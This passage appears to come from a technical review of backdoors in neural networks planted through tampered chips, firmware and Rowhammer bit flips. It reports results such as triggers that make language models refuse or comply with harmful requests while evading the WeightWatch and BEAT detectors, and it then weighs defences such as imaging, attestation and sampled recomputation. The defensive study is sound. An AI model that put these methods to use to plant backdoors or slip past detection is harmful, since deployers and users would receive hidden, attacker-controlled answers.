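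Amgain and colleagues tested only whether these self-generated triggers could make a model refuse prompts. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 99.9% on Llama-2-7B. Without the tampered chip, the models refused 6.4% and 0.0% of the same prompts, respectively.

The chip also raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on ordinary prompts from 10.4% to 17.4%. That increase is hard to reconcile with Amgain and colleagues' statement that the extra refusals fall on triggered prompts and not on ordinary traffic. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, with "OpenAI" as the trigger and prompts about closely related names mixed in, the success rate was only 76%. But the circuit never fired on the related names, while a backdoor in the weights alone responded to 70% of them.

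### Three models and three tasks

In the main experiments, the trigger was in the prompt. The attacker wanted the model to express dislike of the topic, refuse a harmless request, or comply with a harmful one that it would normally refuse. Another language model judged the sentiment and the harmful answers.

| Model | Task | Success without the tampered chip | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Express dislike | 3.4% | 93.7% |
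| Qwen2.5-3B | Express dislike | 0.5% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuse | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Comply with harmful request | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Express dislike | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuse | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Comply with harmful request | 0.0% | 82.0% |

The abstract gives 99.5% as the highest success rate for triggers in the prompt, but the detailed results give 99.9%. The attack also worked on two larger models, with success rates of 78.2% to 96.0% on Llama-2-70B and 69.2% to 93.0% on DeepSeek-MoE-16B.

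Scores on general tests of knowledge and reading hardly changed, but the circuit sometimes fired by mistake. With the chip active, refusals of ordinary prompts rose from 1.7% to 5.1% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 1.2% to 7.0% on Llama-2-70B. An owner might notice the difference by running the same prompts on a trusted machine.

Amgain and colleagues compared their divided backdoor with BadEdit, which sits entirely in a language model's weights. The detector WeightWatch flagged every prompt that triggered BadEdit but only 2.5% to 13.5% of those that triggered the divided backdoor, about the same as for clean prompts. Another detector, BEAT, compares a model's answers with its usual refusals. It caught 93% to 97% of the triggered requests for harmful content when the model began to comply at once, but far fewer when the change came later in the answer.

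### Which chips and suppliers the attack needs

Both attacks target custom accelerators for edge devices, such as phones and cars, that run models locally. Amgain and colleagues exclude data-centre GPUs from HAMLOCK. The circuit has to be where the chosen neuron's value will appear. The design fixes that place in a chip built for one model, but in a general-purpose accelerator, software decides which part of the chip computes which neuron, so the attacker would also have to control the compiler.

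The attacker needs to edit the model and design the chip to match, and a single company can do both. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) describes a commercial chip built to run one language model, and its maker, Taalas, writes of "tailoring silicon to each model". Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with this chip, but even an honest supplier can make edits harder to spot. Taalas reduced the model's weights to 3 and 6 bits, so the weights on the chip differ from those in the public file even without tampering, and a simple comparison of the two would not show whether someone had also edited the model.

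Two companies could also work together, one supplying the model and the other the chip. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to measure how serious a threat attackers pose when they cooperate across different stages. Amgain and colleagues argue that the companies wouldn't have to agree on every detail beforehand, because the chip supplier can revise the edits while preparing the model for the accelerator.

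For language models, the hardware evidence is weaker than the success rates suggest. Amgain and colleagues added the trojan to an FPGA design for a model with 260,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than any in the table. Simulations showed that the circuit overwrote the right values, but they did not show that this made a model give the attacker's answer. The success rates for the large models must therefore come from software that imitated the chip's effect.

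Compared with the original, the altered FPGA design used four more lookup tables (the small blocks that carry out an FPGA's logic), six more one-bit memory cells and 0.07% more power. A single comparison of two 32-bit numbers normally takes more than four lookup tables, so the design software probably used fewer elsewhere, which would make the trojan itself larger than the net increase.

Neither study included physical side-channel tests, which look for a trojan in a finished chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. Amgain and colleagues note that these tests require direct access to the chip and specialised equipment. They argue that the language-model trojan would escape notice based on its estimated size, an analysis of how tools that inspect chip designs work, and simulations with 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, none of which triggered it.

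## Firmware compromise and memory faults

The attacker in Amgain and colleagues' work has to edit the model and build a matching chip before the customer receives either. Attacks through firmware or memory faults can start later. A server's firmware is software, so someone who breaks into the server may be able to replace the firmware years after delivery. Memory chips also have a physical weakness that can let one program change another program's data without permission to write to it. Both attacks usually target the copy of the weights in memory, as Costales and colleagues did with ordinary malicious software, and both leave the model file unchanged.

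### Firmware in an AI server

A server has several processors besides the main one, and most of them run their own firmware. The right-hand column of the table lists what an attacker could in principle do by controlling each kind of firmware, though many servers have protections that limit this.

| Firmware | What it normally does | What an attacker who replaced it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Lets administrators start, monitor, update and reinstall the server remotely, even when the main processor is off | Infect the machine again after a reinstall, or change how it starts |
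| Boot firmware | Starts the machine and loads the operating system | Alter the operating system as it loads, then read or change weights in main memory |
| GPU firmware | Manages the GPU's memory, power and queue of work | Read or change weights in the GPU's memory, or alter results |
| Processor microcode | Defines how the processor carries out its more complicated instructions | Make an instruction return a wrong result |
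| Network and storage devices | Move data between disks, machines and GPUs | Alter a model on its way into memory, or the activations that GPUs send each other |

Compromised firmware can survive erasing the disks and reinstalling the operating system, because the management controller's firmware and the boot firmware usually sit in chips on the motherboard. A microcode update disappears when the power goes off, and the boot firmware or operating system loads it again at the next start, so an attacker who wanted lasting control of the microcode would also need control of one of those. Manufacturers sign most firmware, and a device with a working signature check rejects altered versions.

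These protections sometimes fail. *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware*, by the security company Eclypsium, describes a flaw in the management controller of Nvidia's DGX servers, which companies use to train and run large models. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, and Nvidia warned in an advisory that an attacker could run code on the controller without logging in. According to Eclypsium, an attacker could also have put a lasting backdoor (hidden access to the machine) in the firmware and then controlled every model on the server. Eclypsium inferred this takeover of the models from the documented flaw.

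As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published firmware that alters a neural network's operations without changing its weights. In the nearest demonstration, Google researchers used a microcode update to make the random-number instruction on some AMD processors always return 4. The update exploited a flaw in how the processors check microcode signatures, which the researchers reported to AMD in September 2024 and disclosed in February 2025. An update that made multiplication go wrong for a few chosen inputs would do in firmware what Clements and Lao proposed to do in a circuit. But processors carry out most simple arithmetic in fixed circuits that microcode doesn't control, and most multiplication in large models runs on GPUs.

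### What Eclypsium demonstrated

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published research on changing a language model while it runs. According to the company's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), Nvidia was its partner in the demonstration.

A server can verify a model file before loading it, but the weights then sit in the memory of the main computer or the GPU, along with the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot). International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes a warning in Eclypsium's report that "a sufficiently privileged component" can change both after verification. The attacker therefore needs extensive control of the machine, not just an ordinary user's account.

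The report lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input-output devices as layers that control a running model. Geller (2026) notes in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker who got in through the host could change the weights without altering any firmware.

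The Taiwanese site Yam News (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人*, describes two results. In one, the researchers changed a model's weights remotely and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium puts the time needed at less than a minute. Yam News doesn't name the component the researchers took over first, and "remotely" describes the attacker's location without explaining how the attacker gained control.

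The account also doesn't mention a trigger. If the altered weights changed the model's answers in general, the result was sabotage. If they changed only its answers about one subject, that subject would work as a trigger, much as the name "Ed Wood" did in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film-review model.

The demonstration supports only the claim that someone with enough control of a server can change a loaded model and thereby its answers. Eclypsium also argues that the attack would work on other companies' hardware, that states including China, Russia and the United States could aim it at particular users, and that a small change could push a coding model towards writing insecure code. These further claims are plausible, but the two chatbot examples don't test them.

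Eclypsium also has a commercial interest in the subject. It advertises continuous monitoring of AI servers' firmware in one press release (Eclypsium, 2025) and announces in another (Eclypsium, 2025) that it has joined Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups. But two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, according to Yam News. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them.

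### Rowhammer

An attacker without that much control may still be able to change weights by exploiting the memory chips. Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip restores it, typically every 64 milliseconds. As Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ROBBIN*, opening and closing one row of cells very rapidly makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before the next refresh, its bit flips, an effect known as Rowhammer. The attacker needs no place in the supply chain and only has to run a program on the same machine, for instance as another customer of a cloud service. Modern memory detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early, but researchers have found irregular access patterns that get past this protection.

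The attacker can flip bits only in weak memory cells. About 0.05% of cells are weak, according to earlier work that Roy and colleagues cite, and they are in different places even in two chips of the same model. The attacker therefore has to map the weak cells of a particular machine beforehand, then get the operating system to store the right part of the model in them.

How much a flip matters depends on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the leading digits. The number 0.75 is 1.5 × 2^−1. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so −1 becomes 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping one bit of this number has the following effects:

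| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the mantissa | 0.75000006 |
| Highest bit of the mantissa | 0.5 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 2.55 × 10^38 |

Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of a weight changes it by less than a ten-millionth, which would almost never affect the network's answer, while flipping the highest exponent bit makes the weight so large that the numbers added to it have almost no effect on the sum.

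An 8-bit quantised weight has no exponent, so a bit flip can change it less than it can change a floating-point weight. The weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a fixed step size. If the step is 0.01 and the stored number is 50, the weight is 0.5. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.51, and flipping the highest gives −0.78, a change of 128 steps, which is the most a single flip can cause.

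### Flips that only ruin a model

One badly placed bit flip can make a network useless. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto presented GPUHammer, a Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card's own memory. A single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, as Osborne (2026) recounts in *AI's hidden attack surface*. The model sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, so 0.1% is no better than guessing. Osborne writes that no software patch can fix the flaw, but the card has an error-correction setting that repairs single flipped bits, and Nvidia advised customers to switch it on.

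GPUHammer's flip landed in an exponent. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that quantisation only partly protects a model from such flips. Quantised networks keep a few numbers, such as the biases of an image network, at higher precision to stay accurate. In ResNet18, one random flip among these numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median drop for a flip in the quantised weights was zero. The quantised weights hold up to 99.8% of an image network's parameter bits, so a random flip nearly always lands where it does little harm.

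The CoarseHammer attack targets a model's high-precision numbers and can use a flip in any of their bits. Earlier attacks required the weights and some test data to calculate exactly which bits to flip, but CoarseHammer requires neither. The attacker does need to know the architecture, because the sizes and types of the model's tables determine the order in which the software places them in memory. Further training by the owner doesn't protect the model, because it changes the numbers but not their locations in memory.

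Abumandour and colleagues tested six image and speech networks and four language models. When they assumed the attacker could flip any bits they chose, between 81.5% and 100% of runs reduced a model's accuracy to the level of guessing, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. They then ran the full attack on a real server with standard Rowhammer protection. For nine of the ten models, median accuracy ended at most 0.3 percentage points above guessing. The exception, ResNet50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for guessing.

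An attacker who accepts any bit flip cannot control how the model behaves afterwards. CoarseHammer has no trigger or chosen payload, and anyone using the model would soon notice that something was wrong. To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs the weights to work out which changes will make the network respond to the trigger and still work normally without it.

Rowhammer can also damage the code that runs a model. Abumandour and colleagues compare their attack with several earlier ones, including FrameFlip, which flips a bit in a library shared by many programs and needs neither the weights nor the architecture. FrameFlip changes the network's operations but leaves the weights intact, which no published firmware attack does. However, it too only destroys accuracy.

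### Planting a backdoor with one flip

OneFlip, which a team at George Mason University presented at USENIX Security 2025, plants a backdoor by changing a single bit. The attacker searches the network's last layer for a weight that flipping one exponent bit would raise moderately, such as from 0.75 to 1.5. This weight connects a neuron to the logit of the attacker's target class. The attacker designs a trigger that strongly activates that neuron. As in the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, the larger weight raises the target class's logit much more for triggered images than for clean ones.

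The OneFlip paper reports an average attack success rate of 99.6% and an average loss of clean accuracy of 0.06 percentage points. These figures are much better than those for most backdoors that an attacker adds to a finished network, but they are for a network in which only the chosen bit flips.

### The problem of unwanted flips

Hammering a row flips the weak cells in neighbouring rows, including cells the attacker doesn't want to flip. An earlier attack, Don't Knock, plans for one flip in each page, the 4,096-byte block in which the operating system allocates memory. When Roy and colleagues ran it against the image network VGG-16 on one memory module, it needed 112 pages and caused 3,409 flips, about 30 per page. The backdoor worked on only about 63% of triggered images.

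Unwanted flips harm OneFlip more because it targets 32-bit models, where they can hit an exponent. Roy and colleagues tested it on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules, used one at a time. The table shows their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs on which the original network's accuracy was 93.3%.

| Module | Pages with weak cells | Clean accuracy after OneFlip | Attack success |
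|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

An owner would notice losses of 18 to 41 points. The test may have put OneFlip at a disadvantage, though, because Roy and colleagues were comparing it with their own attack and gave both the same trigger size and position. They also hammered for 500 refresh cycles, long enough for the same bits to flip every time. Shorter hammering causes fewer flips but makes them less predictable. OneFlip still performed well with the smaller network ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest weak cells.

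### Building the backdoor around the memory

ROBBIN, the attack that Roy and colleagues published in August 2026, uses the extra flips as part of the design. The attacker starts with the map of weak cells and looks for a way to arrange the model in memory so that all the resulting flips together make a good backdoor.

Trying every arrangement would take far too long, so the attacker first estimates how much each flip could matter. For bit b of an 8-bit weight, not counting the sign bit, the score is

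s = |g| · 2^b

In this formula, g is the weight's gradient, calculated on triggered images, and flipping bit b changes the weight by 2^b steps. With a gradient of 0.5, a flip in bit 6 scores 32 and a flip in bit 0 scores 0.5. For each location in memory where a page of the model could sit, the attacker adds up the scores of all the bits that would flip there. If a page's flips would total 32.5 at one location and 8 at another, the location with the higher total is worth trying first.

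The score is only a rough guide because it uses the size of the gradient and ignores its direction, so a flip that weakens the backdoor can also score highly. The attacker therefore tests each of the 20 highest-scoring places for a page by applying all of that place's flips to a copy of the model. The attacker keeps the place that raises the attack success rate most, if clean accuracy stays above a set minimum, and then repeats the process on the next page until the backdoor works well enough.

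The attack succeeded around 90% of the time or more against both networks on all three modules. For quantised ResNet-20, it required 70 to 86 bit flips in 13 to 16 memory pages, and clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%. For quantised VGG-16, it required 201 to 434 flips in 22 to 48 pages, but clean accuracy fell by only about two points. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time against a quantised ResNet-50 and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

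The bit flips account for only part of these success rates. Roy and colleagues also tried a defence that keeps the model off every page with known weak cells, so that hammering can't change it. On the Micron module, the attack success rate for ResNet-20 fell from 95% to 62% in the quantised version and from 90% to 49% in the 32-bit version. The trigger, a specially designed adversarial patch that covers about a tenth of the picture, achieves those lower rates without any flips.

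The defence of avoiding all the weak pages would also leave 7.1% of the SK Hynix module and 60.9% of the Samsung module unused.

Reloading the model from disk removes ROBBIN's backdoor and the evidence of it, as with the attack by Costales and colleagues. An investigator who copied the model file to another machine would analyze a clean network.

### Reaching a GPU through shared memory

In ROBBIN, the attacker's program and the model both run on the main processor. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, November 2026) extended the attack to a model running on an integrated GPU, which shares the processor's chip and memory. A separate graphics card copies the weights into its own memory, which a program hammering the main memory can't reach. An integrated GPU can read the weights from main memory without copying them, which saves time, but a bit flip there also changes the weights the GPU reads.

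Timing is harder than in ROBBIN because the software prepares the model for the GPU in stages. The attacker's program pauses the victim's program twice, first to move the chosen pages onto weak cells and again, just before the first prediction, to hammer them. Wang and colleagues used the same type of Intel processor as the ROBBIN tests, with its built-in UHD 630 graphics, and ran three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

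| Model | Weights | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% → 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% → 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% → 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 359 | 91.3% → 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 496 | 93.3% → 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% → 85.1% | 88.7% |

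The average success rate was 88.9%. Wang and colleagues built these backdoors with ROBBIN's method, so the trigger alone may again account for much of that rate. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 11 points, and only the quantised VGG-16 stayed close enough to its original accuracy that an owner could easily overlook the drop.

The attacker's ability to pause the victim is also a strong assumption. On Linux, which Wang and colleagues used, a program without administrator rights can normally pause only programs run by the same user. An attacker with administrator rights or access to the victim's account may have simpler ways to change the model than Rowhammer. Rowhammer makes more sense in Roy and colleagues' setting, where the attacker is an unprivileged user sharing a cloud machine, though their attacker also needs the model's weights and time to map the memory.

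Wang and colleagues found that they could easily detect the bit flips from their own attack by hashing the weights in memory just before the first prediction and comparing the result with a hash of the clean model. This took 2.4 milliseconds for the quantised ResNet-20 and 206 milliseconds for the quantised ResNet-50. The check would miss the weight swap that Warnecke and colleagues built into an accelerator, because the copy in main memory stays correct. It would also miss any changes made after the first prediction, since it runs only once.

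### Tampered firmware and chips outside AI

Attackers have used malicious firmware against ordinary servers. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, which it had found in the management controllers of HP servers. The program repeatedly wiped the servers' disks, and it stayed in the controllers by blocking firmware updates while making them appear to succeed. But erasing a disk is much cruder than changing a model's answers on chosen inputs, and it requires no knowledge of what the server computes.

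Thangrycat, a flaw that Red Balloon Security disclosed in 2019, concerns a chip meant to prevent such tampering. Many Cisco routers and switches contain a Trust Anchor module, which checks the boot firmware each time the device starts. The module relies on an FPGA, which loads its circuit design from a memory chip that someone with administrator rights could rewrite. The researchers changed that design so that the module no longer stopped altered firmware from starting. They combined this with a separate flaw in Cisco's software to show that an attacker could make this change over a network. Cisco issued fixes and knew of no malicious use.

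Thangrycat is a vulnerability, not a backdoor, because nobody planted it. It is relevant to neural networks because Warnecke and colleagues load their replacement weights by updating an FPGA's configuration. Red Balloon's work shows that an attacker can change the configuration of an FPGA in a commercial product, even without the manufacturer's design files. It doesn't show that an attacker could add a working trojan to a neural-network accelerator this way, because that would take far more new circuitry than disabling a check.

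The case of the military FPGA is less clear. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into the ProASIC3, an Actel chip that military and industrial customers used. They analysed the chip's electrical signals as it processed commands and extracted a secret key that unlocked hidden functions. They said the key gave access to the customer's protected design and let them change the chip's security settings.

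Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing any feature to bypass customers' security and said the functions belonged to an internal test facility that was disabled in shipped chips. The security researcher Robert Graham also argued that a leftover debugging feature was a more likely explanation than sabotage, and that nothing supported press reports blaming China. Skorobogatov and Woods had shown that the access existed, but examining a finished chip can't establish why somebody put a function there. The hidden functions let someone with the key read or reprogram the FPGA. They did not make it miscalculate on a particular input, so the case is evidence for hidden access to chips and only indirect evidence for the trojans that Clements and Lao or Warnecke and colleagues describe.

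## Which checks can find these backdoors

A check can find a backdoor only if it examines something the attacker changed, or an output that the change affected. Clifford and colleagues mapped the points between training data and finished program where a defender can look, and worked out which would reveal each published attack. The table does the same for eight kinds of attack, including several on hardware. "Yes" means that the attack leaves a change there, though the change may be hard to recognise.

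| Attack | Training data | Model file | Compiled code | Weights in main memory | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tampered loss function | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weights that misbehave after compilation | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Branch added to the stored graph | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Branch added by the compiler | No | No | Yes | No | No |
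| Memory bit flips | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chip that swaps weights | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Backdoor divided between model and chip | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Scanning the data and the model

Most published defences examine the training data or the model file. Data filters flag training examples that differ from the rest of their class, and weight scanners flag weights that would be unusual in a clean model. Both miss changes that a compiler or chip makes later.

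Trigger reconstruction runs the model and searches for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. In NeuralCleanse, this pattern is a patch. If m marks which pixels the patch covers and t holds their new values, the search tries to

minimise average of L(F((1 − m)·x + m·t), ỹ) + λ·(size of m)

The first term rewards a patch that produces the label ỹ, and the second keeps the patch small. The defender repeats the search for every class and suspects a backdoor if one class needs a much smaller patch than the others. On a trusted machine, this search examines the clean model, so it can't find a trigger that only the tampered stack recognises.

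Running the search on the suspect machine would help against some attacks. The search makes small changes to the patch and keeps those that bring the output closer to the target. This doesn't work on ImpNet's image detector, because an image that matches 299 of the 300 required values produces the same output as one that matches none. In the weight swap that Warnecke and colleagues built into a chip, the replacement weights form an ordinary backdoor whose effect grows gradually as the pattern appears. A defender who could read the chip's logits might use many slightly altered images to estimate how small changes affect them, and so reconstruct the trigger.

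### Testing the system in use

Black-box testing, which feeds inputs to the deployed system and checks its outputs, covers every layer of the stack at once, but it can find a backdoor only if the tests include the trigger. Suppose an owner runs N ordinary inputs through the deployed system and a trusted copy and finds no unexplained difference. If the backdoor fires on a share q of such inputs, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^N, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/N. After 10,000 clean tests, the owner can be 95% confident that the backdoor fires on fewer than about 0.03% of ordinary inputs. That would rule out the carelessly chosen triggers of Odetola and Hasan, which fired on a few per cent of images, but it gives no assurance about inputs that an attacker prepares.

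Testing a chip with pictures on delivery also cannot trigger the backdoor designed by Warnecke and colleagues, because their trojan has no replacement weights until someone loads them.

Clifford and colleagues suggest a test that can run while the system is in use. The owner runs each input twice, once unchanged and once with slight random noise. The noise would break ImpNet's exact pattern, so two completely different answers would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the computation. The two runs must be entirely separate, because a tampered compiler that handled them together could add its branch to the combined program. An attacker could respond with a trigger that tolerates noise, such as a sticker on a road sign.

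They also explain why two other tests fail. Metamorphic testing changes a model in ways that shouldn't affect its answers, recompiles it and checks that the answers agree. It is good at finding compiler bugs, but a malicious compiler adds the same branch to every version, so the versions agree. The other test monitors each layer's output for signs that the final answer doesn't follow from these outputs. An attacker could defeat it by scrambling the outputs whenever the trigger appears, which would make the input look merely unfamiliar.

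### Inspecting the chip

Logic testing feeds chosen signals into a finished chip and compares the results with those the design should give. For this test to find a backdoor, its inputs too have to meet the trigger condition. If a trigger needs four unrelated signals, each on for 1% of random inputs, all four would be on together about once in 100 million inputs. *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (2021) cites MERO, a statistical method from 2009 that chooses inputs that turn each rare signal on many times. If MERO had each signal on for 10% of inputs, all four would be on together about once in 10,000 inputs.

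A side-channel test compares measurements of the suspect chip, such as its power use, with those of a chip known to be good. It can detect a trojan that hasn't been triggered, because even a dormant circuit draws some power and slightly slows the wires connected to it. To get a reference, a buyer can measure a few chips and then take them apart to confirm that they match the design. But trojan-free chips of the same design also differ from one another. If their power use varies by several per cent, a trojan that enlarges the circuit by 0.24%, as Warnecke and colleagues' does, is hard to notice. Repeating the measurement averages out errors in the instrument but not the differences between chips.

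Inspectors can look for the altered circuit itself by imaging the chip. Electronic Device Failure Analysis describes an early method in which researchers subtracted a picture of a known-good chip from a picture of the suspect one. Inspectors can also compare the suspect chip with its layout file, which doesn't require a second chip.

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested the comparison with layout files on four real chips. They assumed that the original layout was trustworthy and that the attacker worked in the factory or in transit. The red team could not add trojans to finished chips, so it altered the layout files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*). The blue team then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

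The red team made ten changes for each chip. Six replaced one logic cell with another. The other four imitated added circuitry by showing unused filler in the layout where the chip had a working cell. The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell with the layout. The results below come from Puschner and colleagues, and the sizes refer to the manufacturing process.

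| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging and analysis | about 36 | about 26 | about 58 | about 40 |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes, and a person could check the false alarms by hand. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

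These results suggest that imaging can catch trojans that need new circuitry. A factory that added Warnecke and colleagues' trojan to an honest layout would have to add memory and wiring, and the blue team found every added cell. Chip size is a bigger obstacle. The 28-nanometre images covered just under one square millimetre and took about 36 hours. At that speed, a single microscope would need roughly three and a half years to image an Nvidia H100, which covers about 814 square millimetres and has smaller features. The chips in phones and cars are smaller, and an inspector could save time by photographing only the part that handles weights.

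Dorschel and colleagues tested whether better software could detect the replaced cells in the same images. Their method, which compares the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots, detected all of the red team's replacements. But they found pairs of cells that do different things and have the same pattern of vias: five pairs in the 28-nanometre library and one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. Most of the closest pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. If an attacker swapped two cells with the same via pattern, this kind of imaging could not detect the change. Methods that reveal the chemical treatment of the silicon might distinguish them, at much greater cost. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid such cells, which they expect to have little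 effect on area or speed.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so the buyer can image only a sample and has to assume that the rest match. A factory that altered only some of the chips might go undetected.

All of these comparisons need a trojan-free reference, which a dishonest designer or supplier doesn't provide. If the trojan is already in the accelerator's design, the layout and every chip contain it, so the images match the layout and a side-channel test compares one trojaned chip with another. Warnecke and colleagues add that formal verification fails for a similar reason, because the people who would carry it out are the ones who added the trojan. In their view, the only workable option is to reverse-engineer the circuit and look for parts that serve no legitimate purpose, which is itself difficult.

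### Tracing where software came from

Software is easier to check than chips because anyone can copy it and compare it exactly. The simplest protection is a digital signature, which proves that a file came from someone holding a particular key, but not that the file is harmless. Clifford and colleagues point out that a developer who unknowingly used a tampered compiler would sign the tampered result, so the user has to trust the developer's whole supply chain. A stolen publishing account, as in the agent-framework case, causes the same problem.

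Reproducible builds can reveal tampering that happened after the source code left the public repository. The developers publish the source code and an exact list of the tools they used, and they remove anything that varies between builds, such as the date. Several people then compile the program separately and compare hashes. If the developers' download differs from everyone else's, someone may have tampered with it. For neural networks, the developers also have to keep the compiler's tuning choices the same in every build. Some compilers time several versions of an operation on the machine and keep the fastest, so two untampered builds of one model can differ.

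But if everybody uses the same tampered compiler, they all get the same tampered program and the hashes agree. Ken Thompson's self-copying compiler exploits this. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test called diverse double-compiling to detect such compilers. Suppose an owner has the source code of compiler A and a suspect program that the developers say they built by compiling that source with A itself. The owner also has an unrelated compiler, T.

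1. The owner compiles A's source with T. The result, A1, should behave like A, although its machine code differs because T translates things in its own way.
2. The owner compiles A's source again, this time with A1, to get A2.
3. The owner compares A2 with the suspect program.

If A is honest, A1 and the suspect program translate source code in the same way, so A2 and the suspect program should match bit for bit. If the suspect program has Thompson's self-copying change, it contains code that A2 lacks. The test works only if the compiler always turns the same source into the same output and T doesn't contain the same malicious change.

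A match shows that the program corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read the source. Automatic scanners look for programming errors, and Clifford and colleagues note that the code for inserting ImpNet contains none, because it does what its author intended. They think that only a line-by-line review would find it, and that developers rarely do one. They advise people who run safety-critical models to refuse both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify.

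### What attestation proves

A program with a sound history gives no protection if the machine runs a different one. Attestation lets a machine prove to a remote owner what software it has loaded. As the machine starts, each piece of software calculates the hash of the next piece and adds it to a record in a protected part of the hardware. The hardware signs this record with a key that its manufacturer installed, and the owner compares the hashes with a list of approved ones. A trusted execution environment (TEE) applies the same idea to an isolated area of a processor, whose contents even the operating system can't read or change.

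Attestation would expose a company that replaced the approved framework with its own version, but not a backdoor in the approved version, because the hash would match the expected one. It also doesn't show that a chip is free of trojans. The signature proves that the chip holds a genuine key from its manufacturer, and a manufacturer who added a trojan would install the key as usual. Attestation would also miss bits flipped in the weights after loading, because it records what the machine loaded.

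### Recomputing a sample of answers

An owner who can't inspect every layer of the software and hardware can save some of the queries, run them again on a machine with a different compiler and different chips, and compare the answers. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, because the attacker supplies it when using the backdoor.

If the owner rechecks a randomly chosen share p of all queries and the attacker uses the trigger k times, the chance of rechecking at least one triggered query is

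1 − (1 − p)^k

Each triggered query escapes with probability 1 − p, and all k have to escape for the backdoor to stay hidden.

| Share rechecked | Trigger used once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore works well against an attacker who needs the backdoor often, such as one who wants to get thousands of harmful messages past a filter, but badly against one who needs it only once, such as to make one car miss one stop sign. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten uses, the owner would have to recheck about 26% of queries. The check also happens after the machine has answered, so it can identify a tampered machine but can't undo the wrong answer.

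The formula assumes that the attacker can't predict which queries the owner will recheck, and that the second machine doesn't have the same backdoor. If both machines use the same tampered library, they return the same wrong answer.

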